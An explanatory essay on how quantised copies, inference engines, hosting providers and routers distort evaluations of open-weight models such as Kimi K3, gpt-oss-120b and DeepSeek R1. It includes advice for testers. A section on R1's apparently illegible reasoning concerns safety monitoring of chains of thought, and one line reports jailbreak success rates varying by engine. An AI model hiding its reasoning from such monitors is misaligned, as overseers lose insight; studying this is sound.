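When a model reasons for thousands of tokens, rounding errors can change its reasoning at many points. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 to 4 and 3 bits with up to five methods. They ran six reasoning benchmarks and three general ones at temperature 0, using 100 questions from each except AIME25, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. The ranges below show the results of their worst and best methods for the two Qwen models.

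| | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average reasoning score | 72.5 | 61.2 to 73.2 | 45.7 to 67.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, average general score | 63.7 | 60.7 to 65.3 | 60.3 to 62.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra reasoning tokens | – | 5% to 43% | 25% to 292% |
| Qwen3-30B, average reasoning score | 74.8 | 74.1 to 77.3 | 64.4 to 74.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, average general score | 73.0 | 71.7 to 73.3 | 68.7 to 71.3 |
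| Qwen3-30B, extra reasoning tokens | – | 4% to 43% | 19% to 60% |

With so few questions, differences of a point or two mean little, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. A good 4-bit copy scores about as well as the original, while compressing to 3 bits hurts reasoning far more than general knowledge. The larger model also loses less from compression. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports the same pattern for copies of distilled DeepSeek models, where mild compression changed little but 3-bit copies reasoned longer and scored lower, especially when the model was small.

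The extra text also changes the impression the model gives. Lian and colleagues saw more repetition, backtracking and self-doubt, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify", and these often didn't improve the answers. Someone reading a 3-bit copy's reasoning might well describe the model as anxious or indecisive when the rounding caused that behavior.

A tester can't infer a copy's quality from its number of bits. Several methods use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Lian and colleagues' 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B scored 28% on average when they used Wikipedia text and 65% when they used worked mathematics problems. Quality also doesn't necessarily fall evenly as the number of bits decreases. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares copies from 8 bits down to 2, describes breakpoints where a small cut in bits distorts the weights irregularly.

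Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, studied the kinds of errors models make instead of the number. They ran five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters at 32, 16 and 4 bits on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, always choosing the most probable token. A larger AI model then sorted the 30,000 outputs into categories. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points. But in the smallest model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, the share of wrong answers that came from skipped steps rose from 44% at 32 bits to 78% at 4 bits. A second AI model gave the same label to most of the outputs in that category.

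Oladri and colleagues' other main claim is weaker. They say that 4-bit compression changes how often the two smallest models reach a right answer through incomplete reasoning. But for LLaMA 3.1 8B, the rate had already fallen from 29.9% to 13.8% at 16 bits, and it was 13.6% at 4 bits, so 4-bit rounding can't explain the drop. That model also wasn't among the two smallest, since two others had 7 billion parameters, and those two showed no significant change. Only the 3-billion-parameter model fits the claim. Its rate fell from 32.0% to 19.2%, which sounds more like an improvement than a fault, because fewer of its right answers had missing steps.

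Tool use can break more abruptly, because a program may reject a request over one misplaced character. Woods first streamed Qwen 3.5 with its experts at 2 bits. Claude, which helped with the project, judged the output indistinguishable from a 4-bit version's, though Willison thought the description of the tests "quite thin". Woods later found that the 2-bit version broke tool calling and moved to 4 bits, where it worked well.

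### A "4-bit" Kimi K3 saves almost nothing

These experiments mostly start from 16-bit weights, which 4-bit compression shrinks by about three quarters, but Kimi K3's official weights are already mostly 4-bit. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, the writer of a K3 hardware guide insisted that the released weights were 16-bit and that a 4-bit version would run on eight H100 GPUs. The writer corrected the guide after another user pointed out that the weights were already 4-bit and that the model is about 1,540 GB, while eight H100s have 640 GB of memory.

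Unsloth, a company that compresses models, publishes copies of K3 in the format llama.cpp reads. Its *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* gives the sizes and measurements used here. The average bits per parameter are each copy's size in bits divided by 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Unsloth's label | Size | Average bits per parameter | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8 | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | Same weights, new file format |
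| Q4 | 1,510 GB | 4.3 | Not reported |
| 2-bit, larger | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% |
| 2-bit, smaller | 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% |
| 1-bit, smaller | 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% |

The "Q8" copy keeps the experts at the 4 bits Moonshot gave them and the rest of the model at 16 bits. The "Q4" copy stores some of the rest at 8 bits, which saves 50 GB, or about 3%. Shrinking K3 substantially requires rounding the experts to fewer than 4 bits.

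Moonshot's training prepared K3's weights for 4 bits but no fewer. A 2-bit or 1-bit copy is rounded further after training, so it loses the benefit of that preparation. Lian and colleagues found that training a model for low-bit weights preserved both accuracy and reasoning length better than any method that rounds the weights afterwards.

The last column shows how often the copy and the original have the same top choice for the next token, given the same preceding text. At 78.9% agreement, they differ on about one token in five. If the differences fell at random, the first would come after about five tokens on average, or about ten for the 861 GB copy. Many of the differences will be harmless choices between similar words, and K3 varies its wording anyway at its recommended temperature of 1. Still, running the copy is a long way from running the released model. Unsloth calls the 1-bit version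 "surprisingly usable", which may be true, but the company is describing its own product.

Copies with similar labels can differ greatly. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 1.46 for the official weights, 2.58 for its own 594 GB copy, and 54.56 for another maker's 619 GB copy. A tester who found the 619 GB copy incoherent would be wrong to conclude that K3 itself is incoherent.

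Even the smallest compressed copy of K3 needs about 610 GB of memory, more than an ordinary home computer has. A user in the discussion on Moonshot AI's page proposed holding the official weights uncompressed on sixteen connected DGX Sparks, which would cost about $100,000 in total. The user had run other models on such clusters, but not yet K3.

Smaller models released at 4 bits avoid the problem because people can test the official weights on their own hardware without compressing them further. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B this way, and it generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on a high-end MacBook, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*.

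### The engine changes results too

Someone who tests at home with llama.cpp or Ollama may get a different result from an organisation that uses vLLM or SGLang, even if both run the uncompressed model.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured the effect of the engine alone. They compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. The five models had 4 to 30 billion parameters: Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, and two versions of Qwen3 30B, one a reasoning model. The four benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), science (GPQA Diamond), factual recall (SimpleQA Verified) and programming (LiveCodeBench). They kept the weights at 16 bits, always chose the most likely token, sent one request at a time to the same type of GPU, and averaged over twelve random seeds.

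DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B had the largest gap, 16.6 percentage points, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference and 61.9% with Ollama. The answers differed on more than 360 of the 1,319 questions (27%). The share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that worked on the same model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

Most of that 16.6-point gap came from Ollama's default settings. Ollama added an extra start marker to the prompt, even when Pape and colleagues had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely and so disrupts reasoning that needs to reuse the same numbers. Turning off the penalty raised this model's score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4. Without Ollama, the gap between the best and worst engines shrinks to 4.9 points, most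 of which comes from an extra marker that LMDeploy adds.

In six of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the engines' scores differed by less than one point. In 20 comparisons, one for each engine on each benchmark, the ranking of the five models matched the reference's 19 times. The exception was on GPQA Diamond, where two models swapped places with scores of 35.35% and 35.86%, a difference of one question. A tester who checks the defaults and claims only large differences can probably trust the ranking.

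Some variation remains even when the settings match. Engines add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, and they may reuse stored results from an earlier prompt. Turning off this reuse changed one GPQA Diamond score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that in quantised models, reusing stored results often produced different text from recomputing them. On problems with a clear right answer, 13 of 20 changes favoured reuse and 7 favoured recomputing, which is consistent with chance.

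The first scorer in that last experiment mistakenly accepted only the requested answer format, so it marked between 13% and 37% of the responses wrong for formatting alone. This reversed the apparent ranking of the quantisation levels. A tester should read some of the answers marked wrong before blaming compression for a low score.

Pape and colleagues did not test any models near a trillion parameters. Larger models may be less sensitive to small numerical differences, but their engines don't necessarily have better defaults. To run K3 in llama.cpp, Unsloth had to use its own modified version of the engine, fix bugs and convert the prompt template. A home test of K3 therefore changes the engine and the template as well as the weights.

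### Judging a model through a slow machine

Colibrì's author reports about 0.1 tokens a second on the 25 GB laptop. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* reports about 0.3 tokens a second on a stronger machine with 128 GB of memory, using the full set of experts. The speed reached 0.42 at best, after the tester let the engine drop experts that contributed little. At 0.42 tokens a second, a 10,000-token answer takes 6.6 hours, and answering all 198 GPQA Diamond questions at that length would take nearly eight weeks.

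A tester in this position will naturally ask fewer questions, prefer short ones and take the first answer as typical. They can't easily tell whether an odd reply is typical of the model or due to chance. Sleeping Robots found that the text "remained coherent" with the experts dropped, but the timed runs were only 24 tokens long, about one sentence. Sleeping Robots suggests using such a setup for overnight code reviews and document summaries, which seems sensible, but it is a poor way to find out what a model is like in conversation.

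Short contexts can mislead people even more, because nothing on the screen shows what the model has missed. In the discussion under vforno's post, one user complained that Qwen3.6 27B couldn't reliably repeat a simple pattern through a single file. The user had installed it with Ollama's defaults, which another user described as 4-bit weights and a very short context. The first user had already raised the context limit, because the coding tool's own instructions had pushed the request out of the original context, but was still using the compressed weights. A third user, who got good results from a related Qwen model, advised people to try a full hosted version first to learn what the model can do when it is set up properly.

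Reasoning also takes up context. In the experiments by Lian and colleagues, the uncompressed Qwen3-4B wrote about 21,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME25 problem on average. A limit of 16,000 tokens would have stopped it before it answered many of the problems, and a tester looking only at the scores would have mistaken those for failures at mathematics.

*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) is a better-informed account from a small software company that bought a professional graphics card to run Qwen models. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still doesn't trust the models to work unsupervised, because they sometimes fall into endless loops or make things up. These faults show up most in models compressed to fit a consumer card. Ellis also dismisses reports from hobbyists whose models run at a few tokens a second with a 32,000-token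 context. That goes a little far, since such a report can be accurate about the hobbyist's setup even though it isn't good evidence about the model.

### What a result on a compressed copy can show

A compressed copy is useful for developing prompts, finding behaviour to investigate further and deciding whether to pay to test the official model. The following rules limit conclusions to what the evidence supports.

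- Name the copy. "Unsloth's 594 GB copy of Kimi K3 in llama.cpp" describes what the tester ran, and "Kimi K3" doesn't. The report should also give the engine's version, the context limit and the sampling settings.
- Treat the result as one about the released model only if the weights are official, or if someone has converted them to a new format without further rounding. Amazon's own 4-bit version of Ergo qualifies, but a stranger's doesn't.
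- Repeated success is fairly good evidence that the original can do the task, because compression rarely adds an ability. A single success may be a lucky flip.
- Don't blame the original for a failure, a loop, a broken tool call or a hesitant manner until it also appears with the official weights.
- Be most careful with borderline refusals and moral dilemmas. If the copy gives the same verdict in nineteen attempts out of twenty, the original probably leans the same way. If it splits eleven to nine, the original could lean either way.
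- Don't rank models by their compressed copies unless the gap is large. The same number of bits can hurt one model much more than another.
- Compare answers as well as scores. Run the same prompts through the copy once and through the official weights twice. If the two official runs disagree on 12% of the answers and the copy disagrees with them on 14%, compression has added little. A provider's endpoint can stand in for the official weights only if the provider hasn't compressed them too.
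- Report a distilled model under its full name, and draw no conclusions from it about the model it imitates.

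## How the hosting service changes the results

Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models through many providers to measure how much a provider's serving configuration affects the results. It averaged four runs for each provider.

Epoch compared scores for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, which was fairly new at the time, across 15 providers, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The model scored about 80% through Together AI and Fireworks, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. The tester's choice of prompt and temperature had far less effect. When Epoch varied both for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which could have been chance.

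Missing answers probably explain much of the gap between the best endpoint and those of Mancer and AtlasCloud, so the scores don't show that the two companies served a model half as good. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. An endpoint that answered as well as the best one but left half the questions unanswered would score 40%. Epoch saw empty or cut-off responses from both companies, and rate-limit errors from Mancer as well. Counting failed requests as wrong answers makes sense for comparing providers, since a customer who gets no answer doesn't care why. For its public benchmark results, Epoch normally resolves the errors before it reports a score.

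### Answers that never arrive or stop too early

Providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and a benchmark that sends hundreds at once may exceed the limit and lose some answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes some endpoints that reported success but returned nothing, or that put an error message inside a successful response. A testing script that checks only the status code will record a blank answer. On a science test the script marks the blank wrong, and on a test of refusals a careless grader may count it as a refusal. Blanks that come in clusters, or much faster than real answers, are usually caused by the service.

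The tester's own software can lose answers too. Epoch's software stopped waiting for an answer after ten minutes by default. An endpoint that generates 50 tokens a second needs nearly eleven minutes for a 32,000-token answer, so the software would discard the answer just before it was complete.

Limits on output length do the most harm to reasoning models, which may never reach an answer. Epoch found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and it excluded providers that allowed fewer. SiliconFlow and Cerebras also cut some answers off below their advertised limits, even when Epoch had requested more tokens. The reasoning usually breaks off mid-sentence, without an answer. Scores drop sharply on hard questions, which need more reasoning, but change little on easy ones.

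Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models and providers, compared GLM-5.2 endpoints with its own copy of the official weights. On a set of very hard questions, the endpoints with the most restrictive token limits scored at most half as much as that copy. A higher limit wouldn't fix every cut-off answer, though, because Epoch occasionally saw a model repeat part of its response until it ran out of tokens.

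A shortened context window causes trouble with long prompts. Artificial Analysis uses long-document questions of about 100,000 tokens each. In August, its *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* listed a context window of 116,000 tokens for Cloudflare's endpoint, which leaves about 16,000 for everything the model writes. Most other endpoints offered 128,000 or 131,000, which leaves about 28,000 to 31,000. Some endpoints reject a prompt that is too long, but others drop part of it without warning. If a model does well on short documents but seems to miss information in long ones, the tester should check the endpoint's context window before blaming the model.

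### Ignored settings, wrong templates and broken tool calls

Some faults leave no visible sign in the answers, which are still complete and fluent. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 32 times for each provider. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the median scores. Six providers reached 93.3% (28 of 30 problems), while Microsoft Azure reached 80% (24 problems).

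A Microsoft engineer confirmed that the cause was an old version of the vLLM engine on Azure, which ignored the reasoning setting, so the model used medium effort whatever the customer requested. Microsoft updated the software, and by 20 August Azure had also reached 93.3%. Groq rose from 86.7% to 93.3% in the same few days. Amazon's endpoint scored 83.3% at first and 80% in the update, and Willison had found no explanation for its scores. The lowest score in the first round, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models and advertises that they keep the original accuracy.

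Anyone who had tested only Azure's endpoint would have seen a competent model that was somewhat weak at mathematics. Testers can find this kind of fault by running a few hard questions at each level of effort and counting the reasoning tokens. If the counts are about the same at low and high, the setting is probably being lost somewhere between the tester and the model. Epoch later found this problem when it sent requests to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter. OpenRouter failed to pass the setting on correctly, and gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels.

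A wrong prompt template is harder to recognise. In the worst cases, special markers or the model's reasoning appear in the answer, or the model starts writing the user's next message. A milder mistake may only lower the score, as Ollama's extra start marker did in the experiments by Pape and colleagues. The API format also matters. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks with tools, differ by 23 percentage points between its own API format and the standard one that most testing software uses.

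Tool use depends on a parser, which turns the tool call a model writes as text into a structured instruction for another program. If the parser is built for a slightly different format from the one the model learned in training, the instruction never reaches the program. The transcript then shows a model that announces a search and doesn't perform it, or that repeats the same call because no result came back. A tester could easily call such a model careless or even deceptive. On a tool-calling test, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22%, while Artificial Analysis got 37% from its own copy of the weights.

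### What a precision label leaves out

Providers also save memory by quantising the weights, and some state the precision in the endpoint's name. The effects are the same as in a quantised copy run at home, such as longer reasoning and different verdicts on borderline questions. A tester can seldom spot them without another endpoint to compare.

As with home copies, the precision label is a poor guide to accuracy. Artificial Analysis lists three endpoints for GLM-5.2 with 4-bit labels, from DeepInfra, Parasail and Nebius, which scored 73%, 98% and 100% of the official weights' score, respectively. Two endpoints labelled 8-bit, from Novita and SiliconFlow, scored 98% and 99%. Avoiding all 4-bit endpoints would have excluded one of the best along with the worst. DeepInfra's low score may have been due more to other settings than to its precision.

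### Comparing endpoints with the official weights

These percentages come from the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 4 August 2026. The company runs the official weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and publishes the configuration. It then runs the same three tests on this reference deployment and on each provider's endpoint.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the current version. One test has 500 tool-calling tasks, run three times. Another has 250 of the harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run ten times. The last has 25 questions about long documents, run 25 times. That makes 4,625 answers for each endpoint. If an endpoint scores $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ on the three tests, and the reference scores $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, then the index is

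$$\frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{a_1}{r_1} + \frac{a_2}{r_2} + \frac{a_3}{r_3}\right)$$

An average like this can hide a serious fault. If an endpoint scored 22% on tool calls against the reference's 37% and matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be 86%. Someone who needs tool calling should look at that result instead of the index.

The repeats show how much each score varies by chance. Artificial Analysis uses this variation to calculate a 95% confidence interval, which also accounts for the uncertainty in the reference's own score. If the interval contains 100%, the company describes the endpoint as within range of the reference, which means only that the tests found no clear difference. The repeats all use the same questions, so they can't show how an endpoint would do on other kinds of tasks.

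| Model | Version of the index | Endpoints scored | Lowest | Highest | Endpoints at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August | 1.0 | 16 | 70% (Cloudflare) | 101% (Amazon Bedrock) | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, later | 1.1 | 15 | 78% (Google Vertex) | 104% (Amazon Bedrock) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.0 | 11 | 73% (DeepInfra) | 100% (three endpoints) | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0 | 9 | 97% (DeepInfra) | 107% (DeepSeek) | 9 |
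| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 11 | 95% (Databricks) | 101% (Parasail and Together AI) | 11 |

The results are better than the GLM-4.6 chart suggests. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference when the index launched, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* shows all nine at 97% or higher. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows similar figures for K3. K3 may have done so well because its official weights are already mostly 4-bit, which gave providers less reason to compress the model, and because Moonshot had worked with some providers before it released the weights, though the index isn't enough to confirm either reason.

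DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 107%, so the reference isn't necessarily the best possible version of the model. The extra points may be chance, or DeepSeek may serve the model better than the published instructions allow. The reference can also need repairs. Artificial Analysis had to apply a fix to the engine's tool-call parser to run Meta's Muse Spark Open. Without it, the reference would have had the same kind of fault that the index is meant to detect.

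Two of the eleven GLM-5.2 endpoints in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* scored far below the rest. DeepInfra scored 73% and Scaleway 75%, while the other nine scored between 93% and 100%. An endpoint that got half the reference's score on the hard questions would still have an index of 83%, so both endpoints must have lost more than that somewhere. Paying more did not guarantee a better score, since Scaleway was the most expensive provider at $2.52 per million tokens. DeepInfra was among the cheapest at $0.37.

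For gpt-oss-120b, Amazon Bedrock has moved from near the bottom of the 2025 mathematics chart to the top of the index. Google Vertex scores 78% and Together AI 81% in the newer results, from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Several endpoints gained four or five points between versions 1.0 and 1.1. Some providers may have improved their service, but Artificial Analysis also corrected the answers to two long-document questions and ran the long-document test more often, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

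An endpoint can be accurate but unreliable. DeepInfra's gpt-oss-120b endpoint had 98% of the reference's accuracy but failed on 31.6% of requests in the company's separate speed tests. Under Epoch's scoring, that failure rate could have put the endpoint near the bottom of the chart.

The index is most useful for choosing an endpoint for ordinary capability tests. It is less useful for evaluating a new model's character, partly because it covers few models. Artificial Analysis publishes reference set-ups for only six, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and Mistral Large 4 are not among them. All three tests also measure whether answers are correct, and a provider's compression or filters can change a model's manner or refusals without making its answers wrong.

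### When a router changes provider in the middle of an experiment

A router adds another source of variation. If one provider fails, OpenRouter normally sends the requests to another, and the user may not notice.

It is tempting to treat this as random noise that a larger sample will average out. But averaging gives the score of the mixture of providers, which may not be the score of the released model or of any endpoint. The mixture can also change while the experiment is running. Suppose provider A's endpoint gets 80% of questions right, provider B's gets 60%, and the router sends a share $q$ of the requests to A. The expected score is

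$$80q + 60(1-q)$$

On Monday, a tester runs the model with its normal prompt, and 90% of the requests go to provider A. The expected score is 78%. On Tuesday, the tester tries a new system prompt that has no effect on the model's performance. Provider A is busy, so only 30% of the requests reach it. The expected score falls to 66%, and the new prompt appears to have lowered it by 12 points.

Increasing the number of questions from 100 to 10,000 a day reduces the standard error of the difference from about 6 points to about 0.6. A cautious tester might suspect chance with the smaller sample, but will be quite certain with the larger one of an effect that doesn't exist.

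A router may choose a provider based on the request rather than at random in fixed proportions, which can make comparisons between results from different days unfair. For example, a long document can go only to endpoints with a large enough context window. OpenRouter also reorders providers for requests that include tools, so a tester who adds a tool to see how the model's behaviour changes may also switch providers.

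When a router switches providers partway through a run, the score, speed or answer length tends to change suddenly, or the answers tend to fall into two distinct styles. These signs are easy to miss in a large experiment, so the dependable way to find a switch is to record which provider handled each request.

### What fixing one provider secures

A tester can stop the router from switching providers by naming one provider in every request and turning off fallback to others. If that provider goes down, the requests fail and the tester has to wait. But all the answers come from the same provider, and anyone repeating the test knows which one to use.

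The provider's name may not be enough to identify the endpoint. In August, DeepInfra had two endpoints for gpt-oss-120b. The standard one scored 97% on the index, and the faster one, Turbo, scored 84%. For GLM-5.3, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 28 endpoints from 24 providers. The tester therefore needs to keep the endpoint the same, as well as the provider.

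Results can also depend on whether requests go to the provider directly or through an intermediary. In Epoch's test, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through Fireworks's own API, but requests sent to Fireworks through OpenRouter had problems with rate limits and empty or cut-off answers. Epoch notes that any such intermediary adds a layer of software, which may have its own bugs. A tester who has settled on one provider might as well use that provider's API directly.

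A fixed endpoint can still change from one day to the next. Microsoft's repair in August 2025 would have raised Azure's mathematics score partway through any experiment running at the time. Li and colleagues found that several endpoints were faster in their last observed week than in their first week of service. A tester can guard against such changes by alternating requests between the old prompt and the new one, so that any change in the service affects both. Repeating a small set of questions at the start and end of the experiment may also reveal a change.

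Using a single provider doesn't show that the endpoint matches the released weights, because the provider may have the same fault every day. Running every test on Azure before Microsoft's repair, for example, would have produced very consistent scores for a model that ignored the reasoning setting. Using one provider does make a comparison between two prompts fairer.

Li and colleagues propose a name for what the tester is actually measuring. They define a hosted model as a service object,

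$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

where $v$ is the model's version, $p$ the provider, $\pi$ the API format and behaviour, $W$ the context window the endpoint really offers, $C$ the price, $L$ the speed and delay, $R$ the reliability and handling of errors, and $t$ the time of measurement. If any of these changes, the service is no longer quite the same, even if the model's name is. An evaluator can use the definition as a list of what to write down. It was designed for customers choosing a service, however, and has no separate place for precision, prompt template or default sampling settings. An evaluator should record those as well.

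The data came from AI Ping, a service that sends customers' requests to different providers. Several of the paper's authors work on AI Ping, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest. This doesn't affect the definition, but it matters for their claim that routing saves money. In their sample, routing cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with the official price and made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% faster than official access. They did not check whether the cheaper and faster endpoints gave equally good answers, and a provider can become cheaper and faster by compressing the model.

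### DeepSeek R1's unreadable reasoning

In 2025, a published study gave a misleading account of a model's behaviour because of a provider's set-up. Some AI safety researchers hope to catch dangerous intentions by reading a model's reasoning, which works only if people can understand it. Arun Jose's paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested how readable the reasoning of 14 models was. It reported that DeepSeek R1 and two other models often filled their reasoning with nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters before giving a clear answer, while Claude's reasoning was easier to read.

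Jose gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA-Diamond without the multiple-choice options and collected three answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the reasoning, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. Jose sent the requests through OpenRouter with settings that allowed two providers, but the saved records show that Targon handled every request, on an endpoint labelled 8-bit.

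Another researcher doubted the result and repeated the experiment in April 2026 with Jose's own code. By then, only Novita and Azure still offered R1 through OpenRouter. The researcher first used both, but Azure often returned reasoning without a final answer, apparently because the model had run out of space. The researcher then used only Novita, which, as far as they could tell, also served R1 at 8 bits.

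| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of Novita's reasoning scored above 5, and the researcher found none of it truly unreadable. Novita's share of right answers was 3.9 points higher than Targon's, but this is weak evidence by itself because, with about 300 answers from each provider, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points. Novita's share of wrong answers was 11.5 points lower, which is much harder to attribute to chance. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Choosing the questions by Targon's worst attempts probably exaggerates that gap, but together the results suggest that Targon's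 set-up had damaged the model.

Jose found the new results convincing. He accepted that bad provider set-ups had contaminated his data, and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have compared providers on capability tests instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He also mentioned, as a smaller problem, that GPT-4o had given a high score to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

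He withdrew only some of his claims. He thought the results for the Qwen models probably depended less on the provider, though he wasn't confident of this. He also still thought that models make some use of illegible reasoning. When he cut the reasoning off where it became hard to read, accuracy fell by 53%. In another experiment, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, he found very little overall relationship between legibility and correct answers.

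The other researcher had written that the illegible text did not help R1 reach the right answer. Jose replied that it might help and still be worse than clear reasoning. The researcher agreed, and explained that they had only meant that legible reasoning would have worked better. Both positions are consistent with R1 getting some use out of the illegible text. The experiments on Targon's endpoint can't show whether R1 would produce such text when served properly.

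DeepSeek's own endpoint would have been the natural standard, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its API. Novita's better results make its set-up more credible, but they don't prove that it matches the original. R1's weights are still available, and at 8 bits they take up about 671 GB, which fits on a server with eight H200 GPUs. Someone could rent such a server, run the same 100 questions with a documented configuration, and find out how legible R1's reasoning is without depending on any provider's endpoint.

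The capability test Jose suggested as a precaution might not have been enough. Targon's endpoint produced 90% as many right answers as Novita's, which is the minimum Artificial Analysis requires for an endpoint to appear in the provider comparison on its *GLM-5.3-Flash* page. A tester who looked only at right answers could have judged the two services roughly equal. Reading twenty of those answers from each provider would have taken very little effort and made the difference hard to miss.

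## Checking that a hosted endpoint matches the released weights

Checksums can confirm that a tester has the official files, but an endpoint returns only text. Sending the same prompt to the endpoint and to a copy of the official weights is not a reliable check either, because even an honest provider's answers can differ from the copy's when both run at temperature 0. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this with 100 prompts on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, and the providers' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

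One reason identical weights can give different answers is rounding, which varies with the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch size alone changed 0.32% to 1.27% of tokens in five small models. At a rate of 0.5%, a 500-token answer has an 8% chance of staying the same. A useful check must allow for these differences but still detect a compressed or substituted model.

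### Tests with known answers

The cheapest checks send a fixed set of questions to the endpoint and compare the results with the developer's. The first version of Moonshot AI's K2 Vendor Verifier covered only tool calls. According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the tool is meant to help customers choose a provider by performance as well as by cost and speed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that some providers' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference implementation.

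In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes its six parts:

- Pre-verification checks that the endpoint enforces the required settings, such as temperature and top-p. An endpoint has to pass before the other tests begin.
- OCRBench asks the model to read text in images. It takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
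- MMMU Pro uses more varied images to check that the service prepares them correctly for the model.
- AIME 2025 sets competition mathematics with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. Long answers expose compression, and faults in the engine's stored intermediate results, that short tests miss.
- ToolCall checks whether the model calls tools when the official service does, and whether the calls follow the required format.
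- SWE-Bench sets complete programming tasks. Moonshot has not released this part because it depends on a sandbox, so outsiders can run only the other five.

The whole sequence took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each, which would cost $1,440 at $6 per GPU-hour. Someone checking a provider's endpoint pays for tokens instead. The mathematics part alone needs 960 answers, since Moonshot averages 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. If each answer takes 30,000 tokens, the 29 million tokens would cost about $100 at DeepSeek's May price for output tokens.

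The tool-call part is the easiest to reproduce. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for a testing program, describes a published set of 2,000 conversations with the official API's response to each. The main score is F1, which measures how far the endpoint and the official API agree about when to call a tool. Suppose both call a tool in 510 conversations, only the endpoint calls one in 475, and only the official API calls one in 173. Then

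$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 510}{2 \times 510 + 475 + 173} = \frac{1020}{1668} \approx 0.61$$

This endpoint would fail, because Moonshot's rough pass mark is 0.73. Simple agreement would look better, at 68%, because it also counts the 842 conversations in which neither the endpoint nor the official API called a tool. The pass mark is well below 1, presumably because the official API would not always repeat its own decisions at temperature 1. F1 also ignores what the call contains, so a second score measures how many calls have correctly formatted arguments, but neither score detects a well-formed search for the wrong thing.

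### A failed check and its repair

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts what happened when a contributor ran Kimi K2's official weights on the vLLM engine and sent them 4,000 test requests. The model made 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's own API had made 1,286.

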